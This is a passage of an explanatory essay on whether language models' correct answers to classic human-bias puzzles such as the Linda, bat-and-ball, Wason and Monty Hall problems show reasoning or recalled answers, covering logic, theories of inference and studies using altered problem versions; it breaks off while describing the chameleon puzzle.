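# Correct answers and sound reasoning in language models on human-bias problems

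## The problems and what a correct answer was meant to show

Since the 1960s, psychologists have written short puzzles that most people get wrong, usually in the same way. In these *human-bias problems*, a common mental shortcut leads people to a particular wrong answer, the *tempting answer*, while the right one takes a little logic or arithmetic. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now usually get the best-known of these problems right.

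When a language model solves a problem that most people get wrong, it may be better than most people at logic and probability. Or the problem and its answer may have been in its training data, since both appear in many textbooks, articles and web pages. A correct answer alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Five problems and their answers

Every human-bias problem has an *answer key*, which is the answer its designers count as correct and the assumptions that make it correct. Five problems appear very often in research on people and on models.

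The Linda problem comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, and as a student she worried a good deal about discrimination and social justice and marched against nuclear power and weapons. The reader must judge whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and an active feminist. The second option cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If ten of 200 women who fit the description are bank tellers, at most ten are feminist bank tellers. Whatever Linda's biography, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and since P(B given A) is never more than 1, P(A and B) cannot exceed P(A). The second option is tempting because the description sounds like a feminist and nothing like a bank teller.

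Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, put the choice to 142 undergraduates, and 85% picked the feminist bank teller. Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", in which case their answer breaks no rule. To address this, they asked another group to rate the probability of each statement, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller higher. When they reworded the plain option as a bank teller "whether or not" she is a feminist, the error rate fell to 57%, so the ambiguity accounts for a fair part of the error but not all of it.

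In the bat-and-ball problem, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, because if its price is x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and x = 0.05. The answer that comes to mind at once is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.00, only 90 cents more than the ball. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, made this the first item of a three-item test and gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them university students. Only 17% solved all three items, and 33% solved none. People who solved the bat-and-ball problem guessed that 62% of others would too, which Frederick calls a considerable overestimate.

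Peter Wason's selection task is a logic problem with four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The correct choice is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Turning over the 4 is useless because no letter on its back could break the rule. According to Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues (2021), in *Tversky and Kahneman’s Cognitive Illusions*, of the 128 students to whom Wason first posed the problem, 46% chose A and 4, 33% chose only the A, and five (about 4%) answered correctly. Some people still called the 7 unnecessary after turning it over and finding an A.

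In the Monty Hall problem, named after an American game-show host, a contestant faces three closed doors, with a car behind one and goats behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door, for example door 3, to show a goat and offers a switch to the remaining closed door. Switching wins two times in three, but most people think the car is equally likely to be behind either remaining door, and they stay. If the car is behind door 1, staying wins. If it is behind door 2, the host has to open door 3, and if it is behind door 3, he has to open door 2, so switching wins in both cases. This answer assumes that the host always opens a door the contestant did not pick and always shows a goat; a later section covers hosts who behave differently. *Responses to Modified Monty Hall Dilemmas* (Watzek, Whitham and colleagues, 2018) cites an average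 over 13 studies of standard versions, in which 85.5% of people did not switch, so about 14.5% answered correctly.

The last problem concerns a medical test for a disease that affects 1% of people (the base rate). The test comes back positive for 90% of people who have the disease (the hit rate) and for 10% of people who do not (the false-positive rate). The task is to find the probability that someone who tests positive has the disease. Of 1,000 people, ten have the disease, and nine of those test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, 99 also test positive. That makes 108 positive results, nine of them from people who are ill, so the probability is 9/108, or 8.3%. The tempting answer, 90% or something near it, ignores how rare the disease is.

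This calculation uses Bayes' rule, a method for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The rule multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the chance of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then divides by the sum of these products. The same rule gives the Monty Hall answer. The host opens door 3 half the time if the car is behind door 1, always if it is behind door 2, and never if it is behind door 3. Once he opens door 3, the probability that the car is behind door 2 is therefore (1 × 1/3) / (1/2 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/3) = 2/3.

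The figures in the medical problem vary from study to study, but the success rate stays very low. Bruckmaier and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 35 studies in which about 4% of people solved problems of this type when the text gave probabilities, and about 24% when it gave counts of people, as in the calculation with 1,000 people.

### Why a correct answer counted as a sign of reasoning

Tversky and Kahneman cared mostly about the errors, which they used to identify the shortcuts behind everyday judgment. But the design of the problems also made a correct answer informative. A correct answer is evidence of reasoning to the extent that a person who did not reason would probably have answered differently, and on these problems that person would probably have given the tempting wrong answer.

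The bat-and-ball problem fits this description well. Frederick found that nearly everyone who avoids "10 cents" answers "5 cents", so catching the error more or less amounts to solving the problem. In the margins of the answer sheets, people often crossed out 10 cents and wrote 5 cents, but never the reverse. People did far better on a problem in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel, although the numbers are more awkward. No answer comes to mind immediately, so people have to compute it. Scores on the three items also correlated with choices unrelated to puzzles. Of the people who got all three right, 60% preferred $3,800 next month to $3,400 this month, compared with 35% of those who got none right.

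All this assumes that the person does not already know the problem. Someone who has read about the bat and ball can write "5 cents" without doing any arithmetic. As the puzzles became famous, researchers had to check whether participants already knew them. Stefan Krauss and X. T. Wang excluded people who knew the Monty Hall problem from their 2003 experiment on it. Kemmann (2024), in *Replication of Study 1 by Krauss & Wang*, also screened people for familiarity beforehand, renamed the host and swapped the car for a suitcase of money to make the answer harder to look up, and asked afterwards whether participants had reached their answer on their own, partly to catch those who had used AI.

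An experiment with students and monkeys also shows that practice can produce the correct choice without any calculation of the odds. Watzek and colleagues turned the Monty Hall problem into a wordless computer game, which 100 students, 24 capuchin monkeys and 7 rhesus macaques played hundreds of times. A buzzer or a whoop followed each choice, and the monkeys got a food pellet when they won. All three species soon learned to switch. Nobody would conclude that the capuchins had calculated the 2/3 chance of winning by switching. The students apparently hadn't either, because when they then met the classic problem on paper, they mostly stuck with their first door, as people usually do.

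Even when people had never seen the problems, one correct answer was never strong evidence of sound reasoning. The Linda problem offers two options, so guessing is right half the time, and with some wordings of Wason's rule, people pick the right cards merely because the rule names them. Krauss and Wang asked people to justify their choice. Kemmann reports that 3% of the 67 people given their standard version of Monty Hall gave a correct justification, a much smaller share than switch in a typical study. Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues (2018) add in *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma* that a person may even state the odds correctly, 1/3 for staying and 2/3 for switching, without understanding why switching has the advantage.

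The finding that most challenges the traditional reading comes from Bruckmaier and colleagues, who gave a set of these problems to 2,643 students in Luxembourg aged 16 to 18. On versions close to the originals, 14% solved Wason's task, 16% solved the Linda problem and 2% solved a medical-test problem about HIV. Students who solved one problem were no more likely to solve the others, even though a general ability to reason past the temptation would have made them so. The statistic that measures how closely answers to such items are correlated, which is near 1 when the items all measure the same thing, was −0.01. Many of the correct answers may have been luck. This does not quite contradict Frederick, whose sharpest comparisons were between people with three correct answers and people with none, but it suggests that several correct answers on related problems are much better evidence of sound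 reasoning than a single one.

### Language models and printed answers

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers train it on an enormous body of text, including books, scientific papers and much of the public web. The model repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in the text, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next one more probable. After a very large number of these adjustments, the model can plausibly continue almost any passage. The developers then train it further on sample questions with good answers and on people's ratings of its replies, until it responds to requests like an assistant.

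A language model's training text may include a psychology textbook that states the bat-and-ball problem and gives the answer a few lines later. Training on that page makes "5 cents" more probable after the problem, as does training on every other page that repeats the puzzle. The presence of a problem or its answer in the training text is called *exposure*, and it undermines both reasons a correct answer is informative in a person. The problem may well not be new to the model. The model also may not be inclined to answer "10 cents", since the textbook prints that answer with a warning that it is wrong. A model that has learned the page can write "5 cents" whether or not it could solve a similar problem that was not in its training text.

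Some replies make the exposure obvious. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave twelve tasks from this literature to seven models from 2023, ten times each. OpenAI's GPT-4 identified the classic Monty Hall problem by name in nine of ten runs, and Google's Bard recognised the Linda problem every time. Recognition did not guarantee a correct answer. The smallest of Meta's three Llama 2 models named Monty Hall in seven runs, but one of its replies concluded that switching makes no difference. Exposure means only that a correct answer could have come from recall, a possibility psychologists had tried to exclude.

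Models commonly write out steps before they answer, for instance an equation for the price of the ball. These steps are the model's *written reasoning*, or chain of thought. Writing them can help because a model produces text one piece at a time and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so later steps can use earlier results. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. In one common training method, the model attempts many problems with checkable answers, often in mathematics and programming, and the algorithm makes the kinds of writing that ended in correct answers more probable. The written steps may not supply the evidence that the bare answer no longer supplies, because a textbook that prints "5 cents" usually prints 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 beside it, and a model can reproduce both.

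Early models often gave the tempting answers. Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues found that as OpenAI's models grew, their replies to problems like the bat and ball went from odd, to tempting, to overwhelmingly correct with GPT-4 in 2023. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found a less clear pattern across their twelve tasks. The older GPT-3.5 gave the human error in about 22% of its replies and some other wrong answer in about 44%, so most of its mistakes were not the ones people make. GPT-4 gave the human error in only 4% and reached the correct final answer in about 81%. Larger models trained on more text tend to get better both at working things out and at reproducing that text, and either improvement could explain the rise in correct answers.

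## Correct answers, valid inferences and recalled answers

A person can arrive at the correct answer to the Linda problem, "bank teller", by tossing a coin or by arguing badly. A correct answer therefore doesn't show whether the person reasoned well, or reasoned at all. Logicians distinguish between a true conclusion and a valid inference.

### Truth, validity and soundness

An argument consists of statements, called premises, and a conclusion they are meant to support. The step from the premises to the conclusion is an inference, which is *valid* if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are true. An argument is *sound* if its inference is valid and all its premises are true, so a sound argument always has a true conclusion.

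A true conclusion doesn't make an argument sound, or even valid. "Copenhagen is a capital and lies in Denmark, so it is on the coast" has true premises and a true conclusion, but the inference is invalid because a capital in Denmark could be inland. "All capitals are on the coast, and Copenhagen is a capital, so Copenhagen is on the coast" is valid and has a true conclusion, but it is unsound because many capitals are inland. With Madrid in place of Copenhagen, the same argument is still valid but has a false conclusion.

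Probabilistic reasoning is sound when it applies correct rules to correct inputs. Suppose a student misreads the base rate in the medical-test problem as 10% instead of 1%. The student then applies Bayes' rule correctly but gets 50% instead of 8.3%. An unsound method can also give a correct answer. A student who always ignores base rates will give the tempting answer of 90%, which is right if half the people tested have the disease. Of 1,000 such people, 450 of the 500 ill ones and 50 of the 500 healthy ones test positive, so 90% of those who test positive are ill.

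### Four explanations for "bank teller"

Suppose four people conclude that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller, and each gives a different reason.

One argument uses the conjunction rule. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This leaves open that the two are equally probable. To conclude that "bank teller" is more probable, the argument also needs the premise that there is some chance Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist. Hardly anyone would dispute that, and with it the argument is sound.

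Another writes, "This is the famous fallacy, so the answer is bank teller." The unstated premise is that "bank teller" is the answer to the famous problem. With that premise added, the argument is valid, and on the original Linda problem it is also sound. But it is an argument about a published puzzle. Like citing an encyclopedia, it gives a decent reason to believe the answer is correct but doesn't explain why it is correct.

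The explanation's weak point is its premise that this is the famous problem. A person who has noticed only a resemblance is *answer matching*, which means giving the known answer to a similar-looking problem without working out whether it fits. If the second option were "a bank teller or an active feminist", almost every word of the problem would stay the same, but the second option could not be the less probable one, since it covers every bank teller and other people too. The same explanation would read just as well, but its answer would be wrong. The next section covers the many experiments researchers have run with changes like this.

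The third person writes, "Feminists do not work in banks." Taken literally, this makes a feminist bank teller impossible, so if Linda has any chance of being a bank teller, the plain option is more probable. The inference is valid, but the premise is clearly false. The writer may have meant only that few feminists work in banks, which may be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. For example, few women are nuns, yet "a nun" is no more probable than "a woman who is a nun", because all nuns are women.

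The last explanation sounds much better: "Adding a detail always makes a description less probable, and 'feminist' adds a detail to 'bank teller'." This argument is also valid with one false premise, since adding "woman" to "nun" leaves the probability unchanged. But the error is small, because changing "always makes less probable" to "never makes more probable" turns the premise into the conjunction rule, whereas the explanation that "feminists do not work in banks" has no content left once its false premise is removed. A later section discusses whether a marker should treat the two explanations alike.

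The cases that Edmund Gettier published in 1963 have this combination of a true conclusion, a valid inference and a false premise. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job, and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the person who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. Most philosophers accept that Smith's belief was justified and true but deny that he knew it. Smith had good evidence for his false premise, however, while the person who thinks feminists stay out of banks presumably had none.

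### The right cards for the wrong reason

Psychologists documented something similar in people fifty years ago, using Wason's selection task. For example, four cards might show A, K, 3 and 7, with the rule "If a card has an A on one side, it does not have a 3 on the other." Only a card with both an A and a 3 would break the rule, so testing it requires turning over A and 3. The rule mentions these same two cards, so a person who merely picks the cards it mentions will choose correctly.

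Without the "not", the rule becomes "If a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other." The correct cards are now A and 7, but someone who habitually picks the cards mentioned in the rule still picks A and 3. Psychologists call this habit *matching bias*. Evans and Lynch (1973) tested it in *Matching Bias in the Selection Task* using all four combinations of negated and plain clauses. The habit gives the fully correct answer for only one of the four.

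| Rule | Correct cards | Cards that matching picks |
|---|---|---|
| If A, then 3 | A and 7 | A and 3 |
| If A, then not 3 | A and 3 | A and 3 |
| If not A, then 3 | K and 7 | A and 3 |
| If not A, then not 3 | K and 3 | A and 3 |

Across the four rules, people chose each card more often when the rule mentioned its letter or number. In *Matching bias in the selection task is not eliminated by explicit negations*, Stahl, Klauer and Erdfelder (2008) repeated the experiment online with at least 300 people per rule. Each person saw only one rule and said they did not know the task. When the rule was "if A, then 3", 12 of 336 people (4%) chose exactly the correct pair, compared with 124 of 300 (41%) when it was "if A, then not 3".

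The choices of number cards suggest that fewer people understand how to test a rule than the two in five implied by the second result alone. The word "not" reverses which number card is worth turning over, but people's choices barely changed. About half turned over the 3 under either rule (50% without the "not" and 56% with it), and fewer than a fifth turned over the other number (19% and 18%).

Wason and Jonathan Evans then asked people to write down why they had chosen their cards, and reported the results in 1975. With the negated rule, people tended to explain, correctly, that a 3 behind the A would prove the rule false. With the plain rule, the same people tended to choose A and 3 and explain that finding the pair would prove the rule true. If the correct explanation had led them to the right cards, it should have helped them with the plain rule too. Wason and Evans suspected that people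 chose first, without knowing why, and made up a reason afterwards. In a follow-up experiment, they told different groups that different solutions were correct and asked each group to justify its solution. People found reasons for whichever solution they got, and were mostly confident in them.

This is a troubling precedent for checking a correct answer by asking for an explanation. But the matching itself may involve more thought than it seems to. Stahl and colleagues found that adding "not" to the rule made people choose the 3 more often, but almost all of the increase came from people who also chose the A. If people simply favoured any card that the rule mentions, they should have chosen the 3 more often whether or not they also chose the A. Stahl and colleagues also tried cards that spelled out the negative, such as "a number which is not 3", so that every card visibly related to the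 rule. An earlier study with 32 people had found that this removes matching bias, but in the much larger sample it reduced the bias by only about a third.

The account that best fitted the data is that many people given "if A, then not 3" test its opposite, "if A, then 3", in the usual incomplete way, by turning over A and 3. These people draw a different inference from the one in the answer key, and they would have drawn a similar one on problems where it leads to the wrong cards.

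Studdiford and Lupyan (2025), in *Wrong for the Right Reason*, report much the same thing about language models. They questioned models and people about everyday situations and found that models sometimes answered correctly for the wrong reason. At other times, models made glaring mistakes because they relied on the wrong picture of the situation, often in the same way people do. Studdiford and Lupyan think that some of these results also cast doubt on how well the tests measure understanding in people.

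### Recalled answers and recalled rules

It matters a great deal what a model remembered when it answers correctly, although people often dismiss such answers by saying the model just remembered them. A model could solve the bat-and-ball problem by remembering "5 cents", or by remembering to subtract the difference from the total and halve the result. If the total is t and the difference is d, the cheaper item's price x satisfies 2x + d = t, so x = (t − d)/2. For the bat and ball, this gives (1.10 − 1.00)/2 = 0.05. The same method works for Frederick's banana and bagel, which cost 37 cents together and differ by 13 cents, but remembering "5 cents" doesn't help there, because the bagel costs 12 cents.

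Using a recalled rule seems to be no less reasoning than using one derived afresh. Almost nobody who uses Bayes' rule derives it first, and the students who solve the Linda problem with the conjunction rule mostly learned the rule from someone else. They reason by recognising that the rule applies, putting the right quantities in the right places and working out the result. They can remember the rule and still get any of these steps wrong.

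Remembering the words of a rule isn't enough either. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe models that correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to apply it, in ways that no person who could give the definition would. They also cite an experiment in which GPT-4 decoded sentences written in a simple code. It succeeded in 51% of cases when the decoded sentence was likely English and in 13% when it was unlikely. A decoder that applied the rule letter by letter would do about equally well on both. People also overlook typos in predictable sentences, but GPT-4's gap is very large. Later reasoning models do much better, though their accuracy still depends on how probable the output is. This suggests that a model can mix applying a rule with producing a familiar-looking answer in the same reply, and that the proportions can differ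 between models.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some length. Given the conversation so far, it looks up the matching entry and prints the reply. It would solve the Linda problem and every altered version of it without working anything out. If Block is right that such a machine is not intelligent, then correct answers alone, however many, cannot amount to reasoning, and one has to ask how they were produced.

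Nobody could build the machine, because there are far too many conversations to store. It is easy to find questions that a smaller table can't answer. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer to 13 × 12, and uses this to argue that language models are not simply tables of this kind. In one of the studies he discusses, researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, leaving out about a quarter of the possible lines of play. When tested on ordinary games, including positions absent from its training data, the model produced legal moves 99.98% of the time, against 99.99% for a version trained without the gap. Van Duijn and colleagues add that researchers could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When the researchers changed this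 internal record of the board, which a table of memorised games would not have, the model switched to moves that were legal in the new position.

In a better version of the table view, the model looks up the nearest entry instead of an exact match. Yetman illustrates this with a translation program that has stored "cat" and "kitten" but not "kitty". It groups words by the pairs of letters they contain, finds that "kitty" shares most with "kitten", and gives the French *chaton*. The program translates a new word correctly without understanding anything about animals. Yetman replies that the groups themselves represent features of the input, so a model that works this way has still learned something general.

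That seems right, but it doesn't settle much about human-bias problems, because the answers there depend on which features the model uses to group problems. A model that groups them by wording will treat the "or" version of the Linda problem like the original and wrongly answer "bank teller". If it groups them by whether one option contains the other, it will get both versions right. Othello also has fixed rules and a small board, and the model had seen millions of games. Its success is therefore good evidence that such networks can learn more than a lookup table, but weak evidence about any particular answer from a chatbot.

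### What makes a step an inference

Philosophers disagree about what makes a step from one thought to another an inference. On some accounts, much of what looks like answer matching would count as inference. On others, a language model might not be inferring even when it states the conjunction rule and gives the answer that follows from it.

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue in *How LLMs Might Think* that bad inferences count as inferences on three otherwise very different accounts. A teacher who finds a mistaken step in a student's homework likewise marks the inference as wrong and does not conclude that the student made none. "Feminists do not work in banks, so bank teller" is therefore reasoning, if the writer actually inferred the answer from the premise.

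On Paul Boghossian's account, a thinker infers a conclusion only by taking the premises to support it. He argues that we criticise people for reasoning badly, which would make little sense if inferences merely happened to them. So inferring must be something a person does, and they do it by treating the premises as reasons for the conclusion. By this standard, a model infers the answer "bank teller" only if it takes the conjunction rule as a reason for that answer, and it is not enough for the rule to make those words more probable.

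Explaining what "taking" is raises a problem that Lewis Carroll identified in 1895. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is another belief, it looks like an extra premise. The thinker then needs a further belief that the enlarged set of premises supports the conclusion, and so on without end. Boghossian denies that taking has to be a thought about one's own thoughts. But until someone says what it is instead, it's hard to know how to look for it in a language model, or in an undergraduate who picks "bank teller" in two seconds.

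Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum drop the requirement. They hold that an inference can be quick and unconscious, as long as a rule built into the thinker leads from one thought to the next because of the thoughts' logical form. The rule can be a bad one, so "If it rained, the grass is wet; the grass is wet; so it rained" still counts as an inference. On this view, whether language models make inferences depends on their internal workings. Gottlieb and colleagues cite some evidence from 2023 and 2024 that networks of the kind used in language models lack the structured, language-like thoughts that such rules require.

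Cameron Buckner thinks both accounts are too demanding, because animals and infants draw inferences without language. Lions seldom hunt giraffes, whose kicks can kill, but in his example a group of lions learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed cannot kick. A lioness who sees one there judges that the situation resembles earlier safe hunts, and attacks. She applies no formal rule, yet she treats the same animal as a danger in one setting and as food in another. If that flexible judgment is an inference, then some inferences are judgments of similarity.

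On Buckner's account, a model that answers "bank teller" because a problem resembles the Linda problem may also count as making an inference. If so, the word "inference" is nearly useless for separating answer matching from working something out, and the more useful question is how good the inference was. On his view, that depends on which similarities the judgment responded to. Gottlieb and colleagues describe a lioness who attacks a giraffe after a storm has left the sand slightly too shallow to hold it, and who gets kicked in the head. She made a bad inference because she could not see the difference that mattered. In the Linda case, judging two problems alike because one option contains the other is a good use of similarity, while judging them alike because both mention a bank is a poor one.

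Gottlieb and colleagues think that language models, if they think at all, only associate, as a person who hears "Paris" thinks of "France". They identify an association by what can change it. Learning new facts does not. Someone who was once sick after eating a certain fish will feel queasy at its smell even after learning that the fish was not to blame. The connection weakens only if the person repeatedly smells the fish without getting sick, or smells it along with something pleasant. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that further training changes a language model in these same ways. They do not count giving it reasons in a chat, because the adjustable numbers inside the model stay fixed during the conversation. Any beliefs the model has would have to be stored in those numbers, they argue, so it cannot acquire a new one by chatting.

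This last step is doubtful. A model shown that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7 will answer that 4 goes with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues agree that this looks like learning and not much like association. Their only ground for denying that the model is responding to reasons is their requirement that a reason become a lasting stored belief. But a person who follows a proof on a blackboard and forgets it by evening has still responded to reasons, so it is not obvious why a model should have to store them.

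In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) argues that "reasoning" is the wrong word for what language models do. He observes that definitions of reasoning generally involve thinking in a logical and systematic way. Training fits a language model's next-word probabilities to the training data, and nothing in the design or training forces those probabilities to conform to logic. When a model is consistent, it is because the data contained regularities that happen to follow logic. Højer would prefer the word "inference", in the statistician's sense of prediction from data. He proposes measuring how much a model's probabilities change when someone rewords a problem without changing its logic, and how reliably the model gives the answer that follows from a stated rule.

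The measurements would be useful whatever we call the thing they measure, but the argument for changing its name is weaker. Saying that a model assigns probabilities to the next word describes what it computes, but not how. A program that checked every problem against the conjunction rule and then printed the right word with a probability of 99% would fit the same description. Requiring a guarantee that a reasoner respects logic would also exclude people. Most of Tversky and Kahneman's students broke the conjunction rule, but nobody thinks they were incapable of reasoning.

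### Ability and performance

Those students also raise the question of how much we can infer from a wrong answer. Linguists and psychologists distinguish *competence*, the underlying ability, from *performance*, what a person does on a given occasion. A child may fail a test of understanding because the question is oddly worded. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, apply the distinction to language models. They argue that an ability can fail to show itself for unrelated reasons, so a single failure is weak evidence that the ability is missing. For instance, many models miscounted the r's in "strawberry". The software that prepares the text may pass the word to the model as "str", "aw" and "berry". In that case, the model never receives the separate letters, and its mistake is due more to the form of its input than to poor counting.

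Correct answers call for the same caution. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests and no better than chance on everyone else's. Perhaps the tutor kept reusing questions and the student memorised the answers. No single test would have revealed this, because memorisation only becomes the better explanation when the pattern of results across several tests is considered.

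However, the distinction can excuse too much. Someone convinced that a model can reason about probability may blame every failure on wording, distraction or formatting, and then no result could count against the claim. Such an explanation is useful only if it leads to a testable prediction. If a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry" because it receives the word in three parts, it should count them correctly when it receives them one by one. Tversky and Kahneman tested an explanation of this kind when they reworded the plain option to rule out a likely misreading. More than half of their students still made the error.

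## Changing a known problem to see whether the answer changes with it

Researchers can test whether a model recalled an answer or worked it out by changing the problem and asking again. An *altered version* is a known problem with different wording, numbers or structure, and its correct answer may or may not change. Models usually do worse on altered versions, sometimes much worse. The interpretation of this drop depends on what the researchers changed, and some changes can't detect answer matching at all.

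### What answer matching and reasoning predict

Suppose we rewrite the Linda problem to be about Bob, a keen cyclist who studied environmental science. We then ask whether he is more likely to work for a renewable energy company, or to work for one and also belong to an environmental group. The conjunction rule still gives the answer, so a model that applies it should do as well as it did on the original. If the wording has changed enough, a model that matches the problem to answers it has seen should do worse, because less of the text is familiar. If only a comma has moved, both explanations predict a correct answer, so the test can't distinguish between them.

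A small edit that changes the correct answer gives a sharper test. On the "or" version of the Linda problem, for example, a model that matches the known answer would still choose "bank teller", while a model that reasons would choose the other option. When a problem has many possible answers, a model that gives exactly the old answer to the new version was probably influenced by the old problem.

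Still, the model might have failed because the edited problem was too hard for it. Researchers can check this by keeping the edited problem's logic but changing its setting, characters and objects. If the model then succeeds, the resemblance to the famous version probably misled it. If it fails again, it may be unable to solve the problem in any form, or the problem may be badly written.

| Change to the problem | If the model matches answers | If the model reasons |
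|---|---|---|
| New wording, same correct answer | Accuracy falls as the text becomes less familiar | Accuracy stays about the same |
| Small edit, new correct answer | It gives the old answer | It gives the new answer |
| The edited problem retold in a new setting | It stops giving the old answer | It still gives the new answer |

### A change that detects nothing

The easiest way to alter the bat-and-ball problem is to change the prices, but for any total T and difference D, the correct answer, (T − D)/2, is still half the tempting one, T − D.

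Suppose a model has learned from the many discussions of the bat-and-ball puzzle only that the right answer is half the tempting one. It subtracts the two numbers, as a careless person would, and then halves the result. If a saddle and a bridle cost $740 together and the saddle costs $500 more than the bridle, the tempting answer for the bridle's price is $240, and the model correctly answers $120. A researcher could generate a million versions with new prices and objects, and the model would solve every one.

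Halving the tempting answer is the same arithmetic as the proper method, but the model may do it whether or not the problem calls for it. Only changing the problem's structure can reveal that. If the bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00, not $1.00 *more than the ball*, the ball costs 10 cents, but halving gives 5. If a bat and two balls cost $1.30 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than one ball, then 3x + 1.00 = 1.30 and a ball costs 10 cents, but halving the tempting answer of 30 cents gives 15.

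The Linda problem has a similar shortcut. Always picking the shorter option gives the right answer whatever the name or biography, because "bank teller" is shorter than "bank teller and feminist". So before running a test, it helps to work out which shortcuts would give the right answer on every altered version, because a high score can't rule those out.

### When the correct answer stays the same

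In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) introduced tests that swap the name in the Linda problem. A token is a word or piece of a word in a model's input. They say a model has token bias when changing words that don't affect the logic shifts its answers in a predictable direction.

Nine models answered 500 computer-generated conjunction problems. Each problem appeared twice, once after a worked example using the Linda problem and once after a worked example using the problem about Bob. GPT-4 Turbo solved 110 problems only after the Linda example and 13 only after the Bob example. If the choice of example made no difference, these 123 problems should have split about evenly. The usual test for such pairs divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum, which gives (110 − 13)/√123, or about 8.7. Chance alone rarely produces a value above 2.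 For Meta's Llama 3 70B, the counts were 253 and 18. GPT-4o showed no such effect when it answered directly (14 and 18), but it did when the prompt told it to think step by step (64 and 22).

Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the name "Linda", but their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the name. The Bob version also changes the biography and puts the correct option second instead of first. Any of these differences could have changed the results.

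Another of their experiments comes closer to a pure name swap. One problem asks which is more likely if Taylor Swift tours in 2027: that her first show is a flop, or that her first show is a flop but she eventually sells over a million tickets. The altered version replaces Swift with an unknown singer named Lauren. Across 100 problems like this, seven of the nine models did significantly better with the unknown name when given neither a worked example nor an instruction to think step by step. This looks more like the human error than recall of an answer, since knowing about Taylor Swift makes the million tickets seem likely.

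The temptation had an even larger effect when the added detail changed. In one story, Michelle is very hungry and finds her refrigerator empty. One option is that she buys food, and the other is that she buys food for a reason that either fits the story or has nothing to do with it. On 360 of 400 problems, GPT-4o got the version with the irrelevant reason right and the version with the fitting reason wrong. The reverse happened on five. After three worked examples, it made almost no errors on either version. GPT-4o could evidently apply the conjunction rule, but when the reason fitted the story it usually didn't until the prompt included examples of that kind of problem.

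Those models are now old. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger contrast in Jev, a model TypeSafe AI built for fast decisions inside other software. Jev returns a choice and a probability for each option but writes no text, so there are no reasoning steps to read. It chose correctly in all 500 responses to the original conjunction problem. An edited version still asked which was more likely, that a person has a certain job or that the person has that job and belongs to an activist group, and Jev chose wrongly in all 500 responses. Its average confidence in the wrong answers was about 95% on a scale where an even split counts as 0.

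These two problems, with 500 responses each, are weak evidence about conjunction problems in general. Imperatrice and colleagues therefore wrote 30 more scenarios and again collected 500 responses to each. Jev was wrong in 54% of these responses. It was right every time on eleven scenarios and wrong every time on nine, so it wasn't simply guessing. The order of the options also affected its answers, although the conjunction rule gives the same answer in either order. Jev was right 52% of the time when the single event came first and 40% when the conjunction came first. In two scenarios, reversing the order took it from always wrong to always right.

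Imperatrice and colleagues rightly say that their results don't establish that Jev had memorised the Linda problem. The edited biography may have fitted the activist group better than Linda's fits the feminist movement, which would make Jev more likely to choose the wrong answer. The paper does not print the edited wording, so readers cannot check this.

Jev also passed some altered versions. In one well-known trick question, a runner overtakes the person in second place. The runner is now second, though the tempting answer is first. Jev got this right, along with an adapted version about cycling whose answer is third, and did equally well on two other adapted trick questions. Recalling "second" would not have solved the cycling version, but a shortcut such as "give the place named in the question" might have, so this is another change that cannot detect every kind of matching. Jev also solved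 the bat-and-ball problem every time, but only in its original form.

It seems clear that Jev's perfect score on the original problem was a very poor guide to its answers on other conjunction problems. That should matter to a company that uses such a model to make decisions, whether or not memorisation is the cause.

### When a small edit changes the answer

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles so that each had an obvious answer. They call the results unpuzzles.

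One of the original problems concerns 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the question is whether all of them can end up the same colour. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the other by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. If all the chameleons end up one colour, the other two counts are both 0, so their difference must have started as a multiple of 3. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no.

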